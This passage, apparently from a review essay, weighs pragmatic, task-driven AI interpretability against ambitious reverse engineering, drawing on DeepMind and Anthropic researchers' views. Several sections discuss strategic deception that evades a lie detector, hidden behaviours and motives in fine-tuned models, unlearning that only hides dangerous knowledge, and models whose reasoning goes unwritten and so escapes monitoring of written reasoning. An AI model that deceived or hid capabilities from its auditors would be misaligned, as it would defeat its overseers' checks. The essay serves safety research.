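Nanda and colleagues would favour frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away, because they think researchers progress faster with regular feedback. Their evidence is informative, but it comes mainly from their own experience with SAEs, which is one team's work on one family of methods. AI agents might also speed up the ambitious route by doing years of work in months. But the agents still misread some of their own measurements, so it would be risky to rely on that speedup.

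The case also depends on how much the AI that people eventually need to understand will resemble current models. Nanda and colleagues expect the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar, so practice on current models should help. Gao expects future AI to be very different, which would make it more valuable to understand why methods work. Models increasingly reason without writing it out, and this gives some support to each view. Researchers need tools to study such reasoning now, but its growth also shows how quickly a useful method, such as reading a model's written reasoning, can lose some of its value.

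### Whether proxy tasks mislead

A proxy task is useful only while success at it tracks the real goal, and researchers who work hard on the task may break that connection. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it thinks "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss all strategic deception. They also share the worry that a good text search could win the auditing game.

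They recommend continuing to look for ways that success at the task could fail to advance the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their post, objects that they never explain how a researcher would notice such a failure, or who should check for it and when. The criticism is fair, because a team that has spent months improving a score has little incentive to discover that it is no longer a good measure of the goal. It would help to have other people design new tests after the method is finished.

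But abandoning proxy tasks would not remove the problem, because reconstruction error was also a proxy. Researchers chose it hoping that better reconstructions would bring better understanding, but such a measure can fail. As NLAs' reconstructions improved, their descriptions got worse in some ways. Bazzani and Mossing noticed this because they also tested the descriptions on practical tasks.

Controls can also rule out some misleading results. Henry reports that steering along random directions in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment did not produce misbehaviour. The vector is therefore unlikely to have worked simply by disrupting the model. It could still contain something else related to misbehaviour, but Nanda and colleagues, who raise this possibility, consider it improbable.

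*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if interpretability methods must always beat simpler ones at changing or predicting behaviour, the methods that survive will be those that win, whether or not they explain anything. It cites NLAs as a failure because they can invent thoughts and because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement. This seems too harsh, since an NLA helped find the mismatched training data behind Opus 4.6's foreign-language replies. But the worry is sound for tasks such as steering, where a method can score well without revealing anything about how the model works.

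Tasks that require an explanation are harder to complete without understanding the model. A researcher must understand something about a model to identify a hidden motive or predict how it will fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### Whether useful tools came from basic research

A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that open-ended curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that nobody can predict their uses. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working them out. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Famous examples can't settle the disagreement, because people remember only the curious scientists who succeeded.

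The recent history of interpretability is better evidence, but it is mixed. Nanda said that pursuing near-complete understanding had been useless for the Sonnet 4.5 result, which required only a pair of contrasting prompts. However, steering works only because models tend to represent concepts as directions, and researchers had studied that regularity long before anyone needed it for an audit.

Other safety tools draw more on basic research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs, which keep the basic design of an autoencoder, in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In the auditing game, they knew from earlier research which layer to examine. The J-lens came from a study of how models use concepts in reasoning.

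Research on neurons has also led quickly to practical tests. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the text that activates them, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. These neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also helped show that most of the tested "unlearning" methods, meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead. A developer who looked only at the model's answers could easily have believed that the knowledge was gone.

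These cases show that basic research can produce useful tools within a few years. Each relied on a partial understanding, so they don't show that complete reverse engineering is necessary. They also don't show how much basic research produced nothing useful, which funders would want to know. Nanda and colleagues accept that ambitious work has produced useful tools, and disagree mainly about how much more of it the field needs.

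### How to divide the effort

Neither company's team has called for basic research to stop. Nanda and colleagues describe ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several", and Lindsey's team has kept basic science among its priorities. Their disagreement with researchers such as Gao is mostly about what the next person to join the field should work on.

Whether to work on safety tasks first depends on what other researchers are already doing, and good figures are scarce. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, put the number of people in mechanistic interpretability in the hundreds. Pragmatic work therefore seems to have been a minority interest in 2025, though the categories are loose and overlap. Nanda judged the most ambitious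 version of the field "probably dead" in that interview, but he and his colleagues say they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

The DeepMind team's argument for moving more people to practical tasks was stronger in December 2025 than it is now. Anthropic's team has since shifted in the same direction, so practical work is less likely to be short of people and long-term work is more likely to be. New results could weaken the argument further. If Cammarata is right that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a dictionary, basic research should take less compute and time than it seemed to when DeepMind's team changed course.

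Access to models is another reason to divide the work. Researchers at AI companies can study new models, their training data and records of real incidents, which outsiders usually can't see. These researchers are best placed to find out why a commercial model misbehaved. Outsiders can examine the neurons of open models or test a new kind of decomposition without a company's help. The division need not be strict, because outsiders can also use probes and prompts on safety tasks with little compute.

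The two sides would still have to agree on how to recognise progress. Nanda and colleagues want to judge ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks, as they would any other approach, though they expect this proposal to be among their more controversial. Gao prefers to measure how completely an explanation accounts for a model. As a shared test, both groups could predict how a model will behave in situations that neither has seen, with simple methods such as prompting and probes as the baseline.
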